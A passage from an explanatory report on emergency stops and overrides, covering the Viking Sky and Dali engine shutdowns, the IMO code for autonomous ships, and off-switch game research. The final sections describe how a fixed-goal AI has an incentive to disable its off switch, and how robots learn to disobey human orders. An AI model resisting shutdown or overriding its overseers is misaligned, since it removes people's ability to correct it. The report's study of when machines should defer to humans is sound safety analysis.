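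Another automatic function made the rolling worse. After the first two engines stopped, the ship slowed below 6 knots, and the control system retracted the stabilisers, the fins that reduce rolling. The ship then rolled up to about 12 degrees, which moved the oil further. The crew extended the fins again by hand less than three minutes before the blackout.

One remedy would be to relax the limit for the last running engine, for instance by allowing it 15 seconds of low oil pressure instead of four. But engines 1 and 2 stopped almost together, so the controllers would have had to select one to keep running within seconds. If the link between the controllers failed, each might apply the relaxed limit to its own engine. Both engines would then run without oil, and the ship could lose them permanently.

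### What the crew may override

SOLAS requires engines to have an automatic shut-off for failures, such as a loss of lubricating oil, that could quickly lead to a breakdown, serious damage or an explosion. The country where the ship is registered may permit an override. A separate SOLAS rule on automated propulsion requires the system to warn the officer in charge of the bridge before it slows or stops the propulsion, early enough for the officer to assess the ship's position and surroundings. The officer must also have a chance to intervene by hand before that happens.

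The exception covers failures in which intervening would destroy the engine or propulsion equipment within a short time. SOLAS gives overspeed as an example, since an engine that spins too fast can break apart. It is less clear whether loss of oil qualifies, because an engine may survive a few seconds of low pressure but not many minutes. The test also depends only on what would happen to the engine. A captain about to hit rocks might want to sacrifice the engine for two more minutes of power, but the exception can prevent this.

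Lloyd's Register's rules require an automatic shutdown for low oil pressure and an earlier alarm for a low oil level in the tank. NSIA describes no override that Viking Sky's engineers could have used, and none of its 14 recommendations is to add one. The recommendations focus on preventing the loss of pressure through better tanks, clearer instructions and more reliable gauges. If prevention works, it is better than an override because the crew doesn't have to choose between protecting the engine and protecting the passengers.

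The crew was able to limit the effect of a different shutdown. As the ship pitched, its propellers came out of the water, and the electric motors could speed up enough to trip their overspeed protection. The chief engineer took manual control of the motors to prevent this. The protection stayed on, but an electrician stood by to reset any trip immediately, so each stop lasted only moments.

Resetting the diesel engines took much longer. After low oil pressure stopped an engine, the engineers had to clear the alarm both at the engine and in the control room, in the right order. Several attempts failed. Requiring a manual reset is a sensible precaution on a factory machine, but each extra step takes time that the crew of a drifting ship may not have.

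### Running an engine to destruction

Avoiding the cost of a new engine is a poor reason to shut one down. Suppose a new engine costs $5 million and a shutdown raises the chance of grounding by one percentage point. If a tenth of the 1,374 people aboard Viking Sky would drown in a grounding, the shutdown would cause about 1.4 deaths on average. Hardly any captain would accept that risk to save the engine.

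The decision depends more on whether the engine would last long enough to get the ship out of danger. Viking Sky needed hours, and reached deeper water only at about 9 pm, more than six hours after the power came back. An override at 1:58 pm might have kept the engines turning for a few more minutes, but they could then have failed beyond repair, and fresh oil would not have restarted them. The shutdowns put the ship in danger but preserved the engines it later used to get away.

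A failing engine can also injure people. An overheated bearing can ignite the oil mist inside the crankcase. A fire would have been especially dangerous on Viking Sky because the captain had judged the sea too rough for the lifeboats.

As a compromise, the crew could have sacrificed engine 1, running it through the drops in oil pressure while protecting the other two by keeping them off until they had oil. Engine 1 could produce at most 5,040 kW, less than the 8,824 kW the ship needed to make 6 knots into a gale. It might still have slowed the drift or held the bow into the waves. But it could have failed before the others were ready, leaving the ship with two engines for the rest of the storm.

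The people who had to make such a choice had different information. The officers on the bridge could see the rocks and estimate how long the ship had. The engineers could better judge what an engine could withstand, but they did not yet know why theirs had stopped. About 1,000 alarms had gone off in the first ten seconds, and the system gave an open refrigerator door the same priority as a loss of oil pressure. The engineers had never practised recovering from a blackout with no standby generator. They began adding oil 14 minutes after the blackout, which was 27 minutes after the first shutdown.

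An override button would have been little use to people who did not know which fault they were overriding. It would be more practical to decide beforehand, as with the Karlsruhe car brake. When a ship enters dangerous waters, the captain and chief engineer could agree how long each engine may run at low pressure and which to sacrifice first.

Crews might then leave the relaxed limits in place after the danger had passed. Viking Sky gives some reason to worry about this, because any engineer could change the level at which a low tank set off an alarm, and the system did not record who changed it or why. For engine 1, that level fell from 4.5 m³ in February 2017 to below 2.3 m³ by the day of the accident. NSIA thinks the engineers probably lowered the levels to reduce the number of alarms, which they had stopped trusting because the remote gauges disagreed with their own measurements. An emergency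 setting would therefore need to expire automatically, for instance after two hours, and the system would need to record each use.

### Four minutes on the Dali

The container ship Dali had much less time. At about 1:25 am on 26 March 2024, it was leaving Baltimore at 9 knots, about 0.6 miles (1 km) from the Francis Scott Key Bridge, when electrical breakers tripped and cut power to most of its equipment. The main engine shut down automatically because its cooling pumps had lost power, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report, as cited by Fortune (2024). All three steering pumps also stopped, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

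The crew briefly restored electricity by closing the breakers by hand, but a second blackout followed when the ship was 0.2 miles from the bridge. About four minutes after the first blackout, the ship hit one of the piers. The bridge collapsed, killing six highway workers.

The NTSB's final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), traces the first blackout to a loose signal wire. A misplaced label had kept the wire from fitting securely into its connector. The engine stopped because the blackout cut off the pumps it depended on.

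An override makes more sense on the Dali than on the Viking Sky, because the Dali needed its engine for only a few minutes. An engine may also last longer without cooling than without oil. In an invented example, an engine holds ten tonnes of water that can safely warm by 15°C, and at low power it heats that water at 2 megawatts. The water would reach its limit in about five minutes if the heat spread evenly. But the heat would not spread evenly because nothing would be circulating the water, and the hottest parts could fail sooner.

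Even so, an override might not have saved the bridge. A blackout can also stop a large engine's electric oil and fuel pumps, and ignoring the cooling alarm would not restart them. Until the crew restored the steering, a turning propeller could also have driven the ship into the pier faster. An override would have helped most after the crew first closed the breakers, if a running engine and a working rudder had then given them a minute to turn the ship.

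The NTSB identified the layout of the Dali's machinery and electrical systems as a safety issue because it affected how the ship lost propulsion and how it could recover steering and power. It also found weaknesses in the inspection of wiring and in the systems for warning people on a bridge. It made recommendations to the US Coast Guard, the ship's manager Synergy Marine, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the Japanese classification society ClassNK, among others. In March 2025, it had already issued four urgent recommendations to federal agencies and bridge owners as part of its work assessing which bridges large ships could knock down.

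These proposals address different stages of the accident. Checking the wiring makes a blackout less likely, and a better machinery layout could keep the engine running through one. Stronger bridge piers and a quick warning to road crews would protect people even if the ship lost its engine. The whole accident took four minutes, so it would be unwise to rely on the crew to make the right decision about an override. The NTSB's probable cause statement also lists the limited time as one reason the crew could not recover propulsion.

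### With no engineer aboard

Both crews did much of the recovery by hand. The Dali's second blackout happened because its generators ran short of fuel, according to AP's *NTSB finds 2 blackouts struck huge cargo ship before it crashed*. The crew had been supplying them with a flushing pump, which, unlike the main fuel pumps, does not restart automatically after a power failure. Someone has to go down two decks from the engine room in complete darkness to restart it. On a ship without a crew, a pump like this would stay off until someone came aboard.

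Viking Sky's engineers moved oil between tanks, cleared alarms at the engines, and matched the speeds of the generators so they could run together. An engineer ashore could do much of this through remotely controlled pumps, valves and switches, but only if the ship still had power for them and for its radio link. Any remote rescue would therefore depend on the emergency generator, which on Viking Sky started within four seconds and was supplying its own switchboard 16 seconds later.

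A remote engineer would also have to rely on the ship's sensors. On the morning of the accident, the gauge for engine 4 showed 1.9 m³ of oil, while a crew member with a measuring tape found 3.0 m³. Trusting the gauge would have been safer here, even though it was less accurate, because its lower reading might have led somebody to top up the tank. A gauge that read too high could lead an engineer to leave a low tank unfilled, and an uncrewed ship would have nobody aboard to check it with a tape. Such a ship would need at least two gauges of different kinds, so that one design fault would not affect both.

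Running an engine to destruction is easier to justify on a ship with no one aboard, because there are no engineers to injure if the engine bursts and no passengers to evacuate if it catches fire. The people at risk are on other ships, on the shore or, as in Baltimore, on a bridge, and they gain nothing from an undamaged engine. A cargo ship about to hit a bridge should therefore use whatever power its engine has left, provided the ship can steer or its propeller can slow it down.

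If the same ship is in the open sea, its engine should stop. Nobody aboard can repair a damaged engine, and with no rocks nearby the ship can drift until a tug arrives. Drifting is safe only while there is enough sea around the ship, so an uncrewed vessel under the 2026 international code for autonomous ships would need data on its position and likely drift to determine whether to protect its engine.

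## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first worldwide safety rules for ships that navigate by themselves or are controlled from shore (Shipping Telegraph, 2026). IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July, but it is voluntary. Its provisions use "should" throughout, and each government decides how far to apply them to the ships it registers.

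### The ships and their master

The Code covers cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's enclosed volume, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels where practicable. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and passenger ships, so a cruise ship like Viking Sky would not come under the Code even if a computer ran most of it.

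The adopted Code applies to individual functions and has no scale of autonomy levels, although Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, reports that the framework defines four. A ship might navigate automatically in the open sea, be controlled by a remote operator near port and still carry engineers. The Code would apply to the automatic and remote functions, and ordinary rules such as the SOLAS convention would cover the rest.

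Whatever the arrangement, exactly one human master is responsible for the ship at all times and should have the means to intervene. The master may work in a remote operations centre on land, and several masters can take turns during a voyage. The Code sets no limit on how many ships one master may command, although a centre approved for one ship may need a fresh review before it takes on a second.

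Under the Code, the master should be aboard if anyone else is. This makes sense for a crew, who may need someone on the spot to order an evacuation. But the Code also expects uncrewed ships to be able to pick up survivors from the sea, and the rule makes less sense there, since it would call for a master on land to be aboard as soon as the first survivor was. The rescue chapter gives survivors a way to talk to the remote operations centre, so the drafters evidently expected nobody on board to be in command. A government that approves an uncrewed ship will have to decide which provision takes precedence.

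### Why a ship should not simply stop

IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship up to 15 times its length to stop with its engine at full astern. For a 300 m ship, that is 4.5 km. If it starts at 15 knots (28 km/h) and slows steadily, it takes about 19 minutes to stop over that distance. A car braking firmly from motorway speed takes about ten seconds. A ship whose engine has failed travels further, because nothing is pushing it backwards.

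A ship needs much less distance to turn than to stop. Under the same standards, a ship in a tight turn should travel no more than 4.5 lengths forward (1,350 m for the 300 m ship) before it has turned 90 degrees. The ship can therefore steer clear of an obstacle 2 km ahead but may be unable to stop in time.

A stopped ship also drifts, as Viking Sky did, and its rudder has almost no effect without water flowing past it.

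The Code has no equivalent of a factory's red emergency stop button. It defines an override as taking control of something under autonomous or remote operation, so the person who overrides the navigation system has to steer the ship. When the ship can no longer continue as planned, it enters a fallback state. SAE defines a car's minimal risk condition as a stopped one, but IMO's definition of a fallback state does not mention stopping.

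### From normal operation to fallback

Every autonomous ship needs an operational envelope, which describes what the ship as a whole can do and its limits, including the area, weather, traffic and radio coverage. Each system aboard also has its own operational design domain. The Code uses these to separate a faulty part from a ship in trouble:

| Condition | When it applies | An invented example |
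|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | One system is outside its domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | One of two radars fails in clear weather, and the ship sails on |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope | Fog arrives as well, so the ship goes to a waiting area |
| Contingency plan | The ship has gone beyond its fallback state | The engine fails while the ship is waiting, and the operator calls a tug |

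Designers should define each fallback state in advance, along with the conditions for entering and leaving it, and should be able to test it. A ship in a fallback state should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

The word "independent" matters because two fallback options can rely on the same system. Holding position and steering for open water both need propulsion, so a blackout like the Dali's removes both. Anchoring does not need the main engine, and the Code calls for anchors that the ship or a remote operator can release in a fallback state. It also calls for machinery and electrical systems that can support the planned fallback states. After a fire in any single compartment directly linked to the ship's control, the ship should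 remain under control or enter a fallback state.

The shipowner proposes the fallback states, with an order of preference if there are several, and the government approves them. The Code does not list acceptable ones. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the classification society DNV, Kasimatis explains that approval will remain case by case, based on risk assessment, documents and tests, and lists fallback arrangements among the questions still open. Practical experience is also limited. Yara Birkeland, which DNV describes as the world's first autonomous electric container ship, has operated under human supervision since 2022, so its service record cannot show how well a fallback works without supervision.

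This freedom makes the definitions matter more, and two of them are weak. A fallback state should not create an "intolerable risk", which the Code defines as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. That leaves the owner and the government to agree on what is tolerable. The chapter on system design also describes a fallback state as continuing at reduced performance, which the chapter on operations calls a degraded state. An owner could therefore argue that sailing on slowly with a failed radar counts as a fallback. Smith makes a similar complaint about cars, that a loose enough definition lets every system pass.

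The Code handles recovery better than the car rules that Kröger and Brettin compared, because every fallback plan for a ship should include how the ship leaves the fallback state. The designer decides whether a human has to approve the restart.

### When the link fails

Under the code, a single failure should not reduce the capacity of the connection between a ship and its remote operations centre. If the connection breaks or deteriorates, the ship should take predefined measures, which include entering a fallback state "when necessary". German law requires a driverless car to enter a minimal risk condition whenever its link breaks. The code's looser rule suits ships better, because a ship that can navigate by itself in the open sea may be safest if it keeps going.

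The Code is stricter if the link fails after a security incident. The ship should then enter a fallback state and stay there until it has secure communications again. But the cause of the failure may be unclear, since jamming can look much like a faulty antenna. If the ship's software treats every unexplained loss as an attack, anybody with a jammer can force the ship into a fallback state, and anybody who has read its plans knows where it will wait. If the software treats the loss as an ordinary fault, the ship may sail on while an attacker feeds it false satellite positions.

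The Code also covers attacks on the remote operations centre. There should be a separate kill switch that cuts off the centre's communications and control but leaves the ship running. The ship then enters a fallback state unless somebody takes control from another location, including on board. The compromised centre may reconnect only after somebody has confirmed that it is secure. The cars in Austin had no such protection and kept accepting commands from anyone with a valid password.

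### Handing over control

When one centre hands control of a ship to another, the two must exchange all the necessary information, and both the centre and the ship should show clearly who has control. Control should never lapse during the transfer, and two locations should never have it at once. A transfer should still be possible if the centre in control has failed.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose a centre in Bergen loses its link while it has control, and a centre in Oslo takes over. The staff in Bergen may not know that Oslo has control, and when their link returns they may send a course change that conflicts with Oslo's. The ship could prevent this by requiring Bergen to release control first, but then nobody could take over if the Bergen centre had burned down.

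The ship could keep its own record of which centre is in charge and ignore the other. Once Oslo proved its identity, the ship would switch to it and reject later orders from Bergen. But an intruder who could imitate Oslo would gain control and lock out the real operators. Requiring the master to confirm the transfer over a second channel would make that harder, but it would also delay the transfer in an emergency.

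### A lost link in a busy strait

Suppose a 150 m cargo ship with nobody aboard is doing 12 knots through a strait with a traffic separation scheme, where ships going in opposite directions use separate lanes. Its lane is 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) wide, and it has 20 nautical miles still to go. A 300 m ship is following 2 nautical miles behind at 16 knots. The smaller ship loses its link, but its engine, steering, sensors and navigation software still work. The international collision regulations, which the Code requires autonomous ships to obey, treat its four options differently:

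| Option | What it needs | Position under the collision regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Engine, steering, sensors and collision-avoidance software | An ordinary power-driven vessel that must keep a lookout and give way when required |
| Hold position | All of the above, usually side thrusters, and power for as long as it waits | Still "under way", so it has the same duties |
| Anchor | Low speed, suitable depth and seabed, and a remote or automatic anchor release | Other ships steer around it, but ships should avoid anchoring in a traffic lane as far as practicable |
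| Turn away | The same as carrying on, plus free water and an accurate chart | It should leave the lane at a small angle, and may enter the zone between the lanes only for limited reasons, such as immediate danger |

If the ship carried on, other ships would notice nothing unusual, and it would be through the strait in 100 minutes. But with the link down, nobody could correct its software during that time, and another ship that radioed to agree on how to pass might get no reply. The regulations also require a lookout by sight and hearing. No person would be keeping one, and it is not settled whether cameras and microphones are enough.

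**Hold position.** The ship may need 2.25 km and 12 minutes to stop. If the ship behind did nothing, it would reach the first ship at about the time the first ship stopped. Officers on the ship behind would have roughly three minutes to notice the problem and still stop in time. After that, they would have to steer around the first ship.

The stationary ship would legally still be under way, so it would have to give way to some vessels while barely able to move. It could try to escape this duty by showing the two red lights of a vessel "not under command", which other ships must avoid. But that status is for ships that cannot manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances, and this one has a working engine and rudder. A ship that depended entirely on a remote operator for its steering would have a better claim, because losing the link would leave it unable to manoeuvre.

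An **anchored** ship needs no engine power to stay put, so it can wait for days. But to anchor, it first has to slow almost to a standstill, with the same danger from behind. In 50 m of water with 250 m of chain, the ship could swing around a circle about 800 m across, more than a fifth of the lane's width. The anchor may also drag, as both of Viking Sky's did. It may damage a cable on the seabed, so the Code's instruction to avoid harming infrastructure would rule out anchoring in parts of many straits.

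The ship could turn away and leave the lane. From the middle, it could reach the edge in five minutes by heading straight for it, or in about 19 minutes at a 15-degree angle, which is closer to what the regulations call for. Turning away is a good choice if there is a sheltered anchorage on that side, but not if there are fishing boats or shallows.

For this ship, carrying on to a waiting area beyond the strait is probably the safest plan, as long as its software has proved reliable in similar traffic. It should allow a few minutes for the link to return before it changes anything, since at 12 knots it covers only 370 m a minute. A ship without its own navigation software cannot safely carry on or turn away without a link, so it should not enter the strait unless it has a second, independent link or somebody aboard who can steer. The Code allows both approaches because owners set the connection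 requirements and the conditions for entering fallback separately for each part of the voyage.

The case for carrying on is even stronger if several ships lose contact together, for instance because they use the same satellite service. If ten ships all anchored, they could close the strait, much as Baidu's stopped cars blocked roads in Wuhan, whereas they would be ordinary traffic if they carried on. Under the Code, risk assessments should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, but only within one ship's operational envelope, so an owner with one ship in the strait may never consider what the other nine will do.

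### The master's real control

A ship's master may be responsible for the ship but lack the information, time, authority or technical means to do what the job requires. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. He thinks this term describes the danger more precisely than the often-discussed "responsibility gap", because the Code always names somebody as responsible.

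Under the Code, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and immediate, but operators should also have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take charge. If a master on land needs three minutes to do so, a ship at 15 knots covers 1.4 km in that time, and a 300 m ship may need another 1.35 km to turn. The master must therefore learn of an obstacle when it is still at least 2.7 km ahead. An immediate override helps only a person who is already watching that ship, which becomes less likely as the master monitors more ships.

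A remote override also needs a working link. The Code says that operators should "always" be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions, but nobody can do so on an uncrewed ship that has lost its link. The Code's fallback rules cover this situation, but the takeover rule does not account for it.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a broader contradiction in the Code, which defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention and then requires human oversight. But a function can work without intervention while a person remains able to intervene, as in a level 3 car. Her doubt that any function can be completely autonomous in practice is more convincing, since the Code expects somebody always to be ready to take over.

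Friedman also criticises the Code for covering cybersecurity thinly and focusing mostly on risks to the ship rather than risks the ship creates for others. She was working from a draft, and the adopted text contains the measures for a compromised control centre, though it leaves much of the technical detail to separate guidelines. Her point about risks to others still has force. A foreign ship has a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial waters, and Friedman warns that a ship whose sensors gather information about the coast, even unintentionally, might lose that right.

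A fallback state could make that dispute more likely. The law of the sea allows a ship in innocent passage to stop or anchor only in limited cases, such as ordinary navigation, force majeure or distress. If an uncrewed ship loses its link and waits off a naval base with its cameras running, its operator may consider it in distress, while the coastal state sees a spy ship. Owners could reduce the risk by choosing waiting areas in advance and telling the coastal state about them.

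The Code does not settle who is liable if a fallback goes wrong. As Leite Neves da Luz points out, it deals with operational responsibility and leaves civil and criminal liability to other law. It also has no counterpart to the German rule that a car must refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. The navigation system should be able to validate a voyage plan before carrying it out, but the Code does not specify whether the ship should carry out a remote master's order to turn suddenly towards another ship.

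### Towards a binding code

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), work on a mandatory version of the Code is due to begin in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The International Association of Classification Societies, or IACS (2026), records that the Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO body responsible, adopted the voluntary Code at its 111th session, one session later than planned.

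Before drafting the binding version, IMO plans an "experience-building phase" in which governments and companies submit data. The committee is to take up the framework for this phase at its next meeting, the *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise the framework then, but IMO lists only the re-establishment of a working group to develop it. If the group takes another year to agree on what data to collect, governments could have little time to gather any before 2028.

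Kasimatis defends the voluntary period as a way to test different designs before finalizing the rules. Shipping Australia argues that the period should be a stress test rather than a passive reporting exercise. The small number of crewless ships and the rarity of serious accidents support that view. If 20 ships sailed for two years without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% per ship per year. Owners who volunteer their data may also be the ones with the best results.

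Leite Neves da Luz would therefore test the difficult moments, including transfers between centres, poor connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships and overrides under time pressure. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine voyages. A company could deliberately cut the link to a ship in open water, with a crew aboard, and record whether the ship reached its fallback state and how long the master took to regain control. Doing this monthly on twenty ships would produce 480 trials in two years.

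## The off-switch game and costly stops

Neither the code for autonomous ships nor German law specifies how sure a machine must be of a danger before it refuses an order. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced this kind of problem to a game simple enough to solve exactly. Writing about artificial intelligence in general rather than vehicles, they asked when a machine built to serve a person would let that person switch it off.

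### A robot that can wait for an answer

The players are a human and a robot. The robot has one particular action in mind, such as continuing a trip, and three choices:

- It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can announce the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Let *U* be the value of the action to the human. The human knows *U* but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it knows only how likely each value of *U* is. Switching the robot off has a value of 0.

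A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot in the game differs in that it treats its estimate of *U* as uncertain and the human's decision as evidence about *U*.

If the robot acts at once, it can expect E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. Without asking, the best it can do is the larger of the two, max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits, a rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative, so the result is max(*U*, 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must then be true on average:

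E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

So an uncertain robot never loses by deferring to a rational human. It gains whenever *U* could be either positive or negative, because it learns which from the human's answer without giving anything up.

Suppose continuing is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Continuing without asking has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. Deferring to a rational human is worth 9, because she allows the good trips and stops the bad ones.

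The result depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If she pressed it at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of 4. It depends just as much on the robot being uncertain about *U*. A robot that knew *U* would have nothing to learn from the human, and any mistake she made could only do harm.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would be a bad idea, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. With more uncertainty than that, it waits more and achieves less, and the loss is greater when it has many actions to choose from. The game also assumes no loss from waiting for the human's answer. If waiting reduced the payoff by 5, deferring even to a perfect human would be no better than acting, and robotaxis queueing for help in a blackout can easily face a loss that large.

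### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the trip is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 50 × *e* = 9 − 14*e*

This is more than 4 as long as *e* is below 5/14, or about 0.36. The human can be wrong a third of the time and still be worth asking, because she sometimes prevents a loss of 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would hardly understand a fault in its driving. A passenger stop button raises the same problem whenever a child can reach it.

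To model less extreme cases, they use a human who is "noisily rational" and makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic human. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the action's value. The second is the loss that random overruling would cause. With the toddler, the first term is close to zero.

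The bell curve and the particular pattern of mistakes are both convenient assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed them. They showed that the robot needs only five numbers, whatever its belief and whatever mistakes the human makes:

- the probability *p* that the action is good;
- its average value *G* when it is good;
- its average value *B*, a negative number, when it is bad;
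- the probability *r*₁ that the human chooses correctly when it is good;
- the probability *r*₂ that she chooses correctly when it is bad.

Acting is worth *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*, and deferring is worth *p r*₁*G* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₂)*B*. The example's numbers give 9 − 14*e* again. The printed theorem has *r*₂ where it should have 1 − *r*₂, although its proof has the correct term. The corollary repeats the error, and under the printed formula the robot should never prefer to act alone, however poor the human's judgement.

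This model treats human error as a brief attempt by the human to minimise her own utility, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their own model, the human means well but has limited time or cannot tell two similar options apart, and the robot has to learn her preferences from her choices. They also reach the original conclusion that a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

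The running example is a robot that suggests a new risotto recipe to someone who already has a good one. If she rejects the suggestion, she still gets her usual risotto. Someone who stops a car on a motorway has no comparably good fallback.

### When stopping is dangerous

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give being off a value of 0. This report extends their game by giving stopping a value of −20, because the car would be standing in a lane with moving traffic. A value of 0 now means the car is safely parked.

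The car still does better by deferring to a rational human when a stop in a live lane is worth −20. She stops the car only when continuing would be worth −50, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, while acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The original paper could set the value of being off to zero because the other outcomes can be measured relative to it, and the proof still holds with −20 in place of 0. Relative to a stop in a live lane, a good trip is worth +30 and a bad one −30.

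The difference comes from the losses caused by the human's mistakes. Wrongly stopping a good trip now loses 30 instead of 10, while wrongly allowing a bad one loses 30 instead of 50, because stopping has become worse. Good trips are nine times as common as bad ones, so the first change outweighs the second. Deferring is worth 7 − 30*e*, which exceeds 4 only when *e* is below 0.10.

The table repeats the calculation for other places. The costs are invented.

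| Where the car would stop | Cost of stopping | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring beats acting while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 0 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Hard shoulder | 2 | 8.8 | 0.31 |
| Live lane | 20 | 7 | 0.10 |
| Live lane in fog | 40 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Level crossing | 50 | 4 | Never |

In the live lane, the rate of wrong stops also matters far more than the rate of wrong approvals. If the human wrongly stops a fraction *x* of good trips and wrongly allows a fraction *y* of bad ones, deferring is worth 7 − 27*x* − 3*y*. Even if an operator catches every bad trip, stopping one good trip in nine cancels the whole benefit of asking. "If in doubt, press stop" is therefore poor advice in the live lane, although it is good advice in the car park.

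People may take more care when more is at stake, as noisily rational humans do, but whether this helps depends on what they know. With β = 10, a human who counts the danger of stopping compares outcomes whose values differ by 30 and errs about 5% of the time, so deferring to her is worth about 5.6. If she thinks stopping carries no danger, she wrongly stops 27% of the good trips, and deferring to her is worth about −0.3. A remote operator watching only the road ahead could easily miss the danger of stopping.

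Another remedy is to give the human a better option than "go" or "off". *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the robot either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. If the robot asks and the human is overseeing, she may switch it off or substitute another action. In the example, replacing a stop in the lane with a stop on the hard shoulder raises the tolerable error rate from 0.10 to 0.31.

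Overman and Bayati prove that if the human's and robot's rewards meet certain conditions, a robot that gains by acting more independently cannot make the human worse off. They treat those conditions as requirements for the designer to meet. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the robot learned to ask the human near the lava, and the pair avoided every violation even though the human only picked at random among moves that were immediately safe. The human in their model can intervene only when the robot asks, so the model is useful for robotaxis that request help but doesn't cover kill switches.

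### Robots that learn when to disobey

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about *U*. A real machine would have to learn what people want, partly from the orders they give it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how well that works. They begin with the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not give control to a child who accidentally switches on the manual driving mode.

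Milli and colleagues model a human who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. The human knows how much she cares about each feature of the outcome, and the robot estimates this from her past orders. A blindly obedient robot can never do better than the orders it receives. They prove that the best possible robot does at least as well on average, and that it is blindly obedient only if the human is perfectly rational.

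In one simulation, a robot had ten possible actions, each described by ten features. It took orders from a noisily rational human, who was more likely to order better actions but sometimes made mistakes. At first the robot mostly obeyed. As it learned her preferences, it obeyed less and earned more reward, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. When her orders were more erratic, the robot had more room to improve on them but took longer to learn her preferences.

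All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues tested two ways in which it could be wrong:

- The robot may misjudge how erratic she is. This made no difference to a robot that used the single best-fitting estimate of her preferences (the maximum likelihood estimate). It did change the behaviour of the supposedly optimal robot, which also relies on prior beliefs.
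- The robot may have the wrong list of things she cares about. With irrelevant extra features, it was more obedient than it should have been and still ended up outperforming blind obedience. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders.

The worrying case for a vehicle is a model with missing features. A car's model of its passenger might cover speed, comfort and arrival time but not smoke. If the passenger smells burning and orders the car to stop, nothing in the model accounts for the order, so the car treats it as human error and drives on.

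Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how many of them, each taken alone, some set of preferences could explain. If it finds too many that none could explain, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this largely protected the robot with missing features and didn't make the others perform worse.

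Ten ordinary trips would not reveal the gap about smoke, though, because nobody gives an order about smoke until there is some. The test detects gaps that show up in everyday orders, but emergency controls exist for rare orders. This strengthens the paper's conclusion that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should, for now, "err on the side of obedience".

### What only one side can see

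So far the human has known everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the situation. In their main example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

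| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

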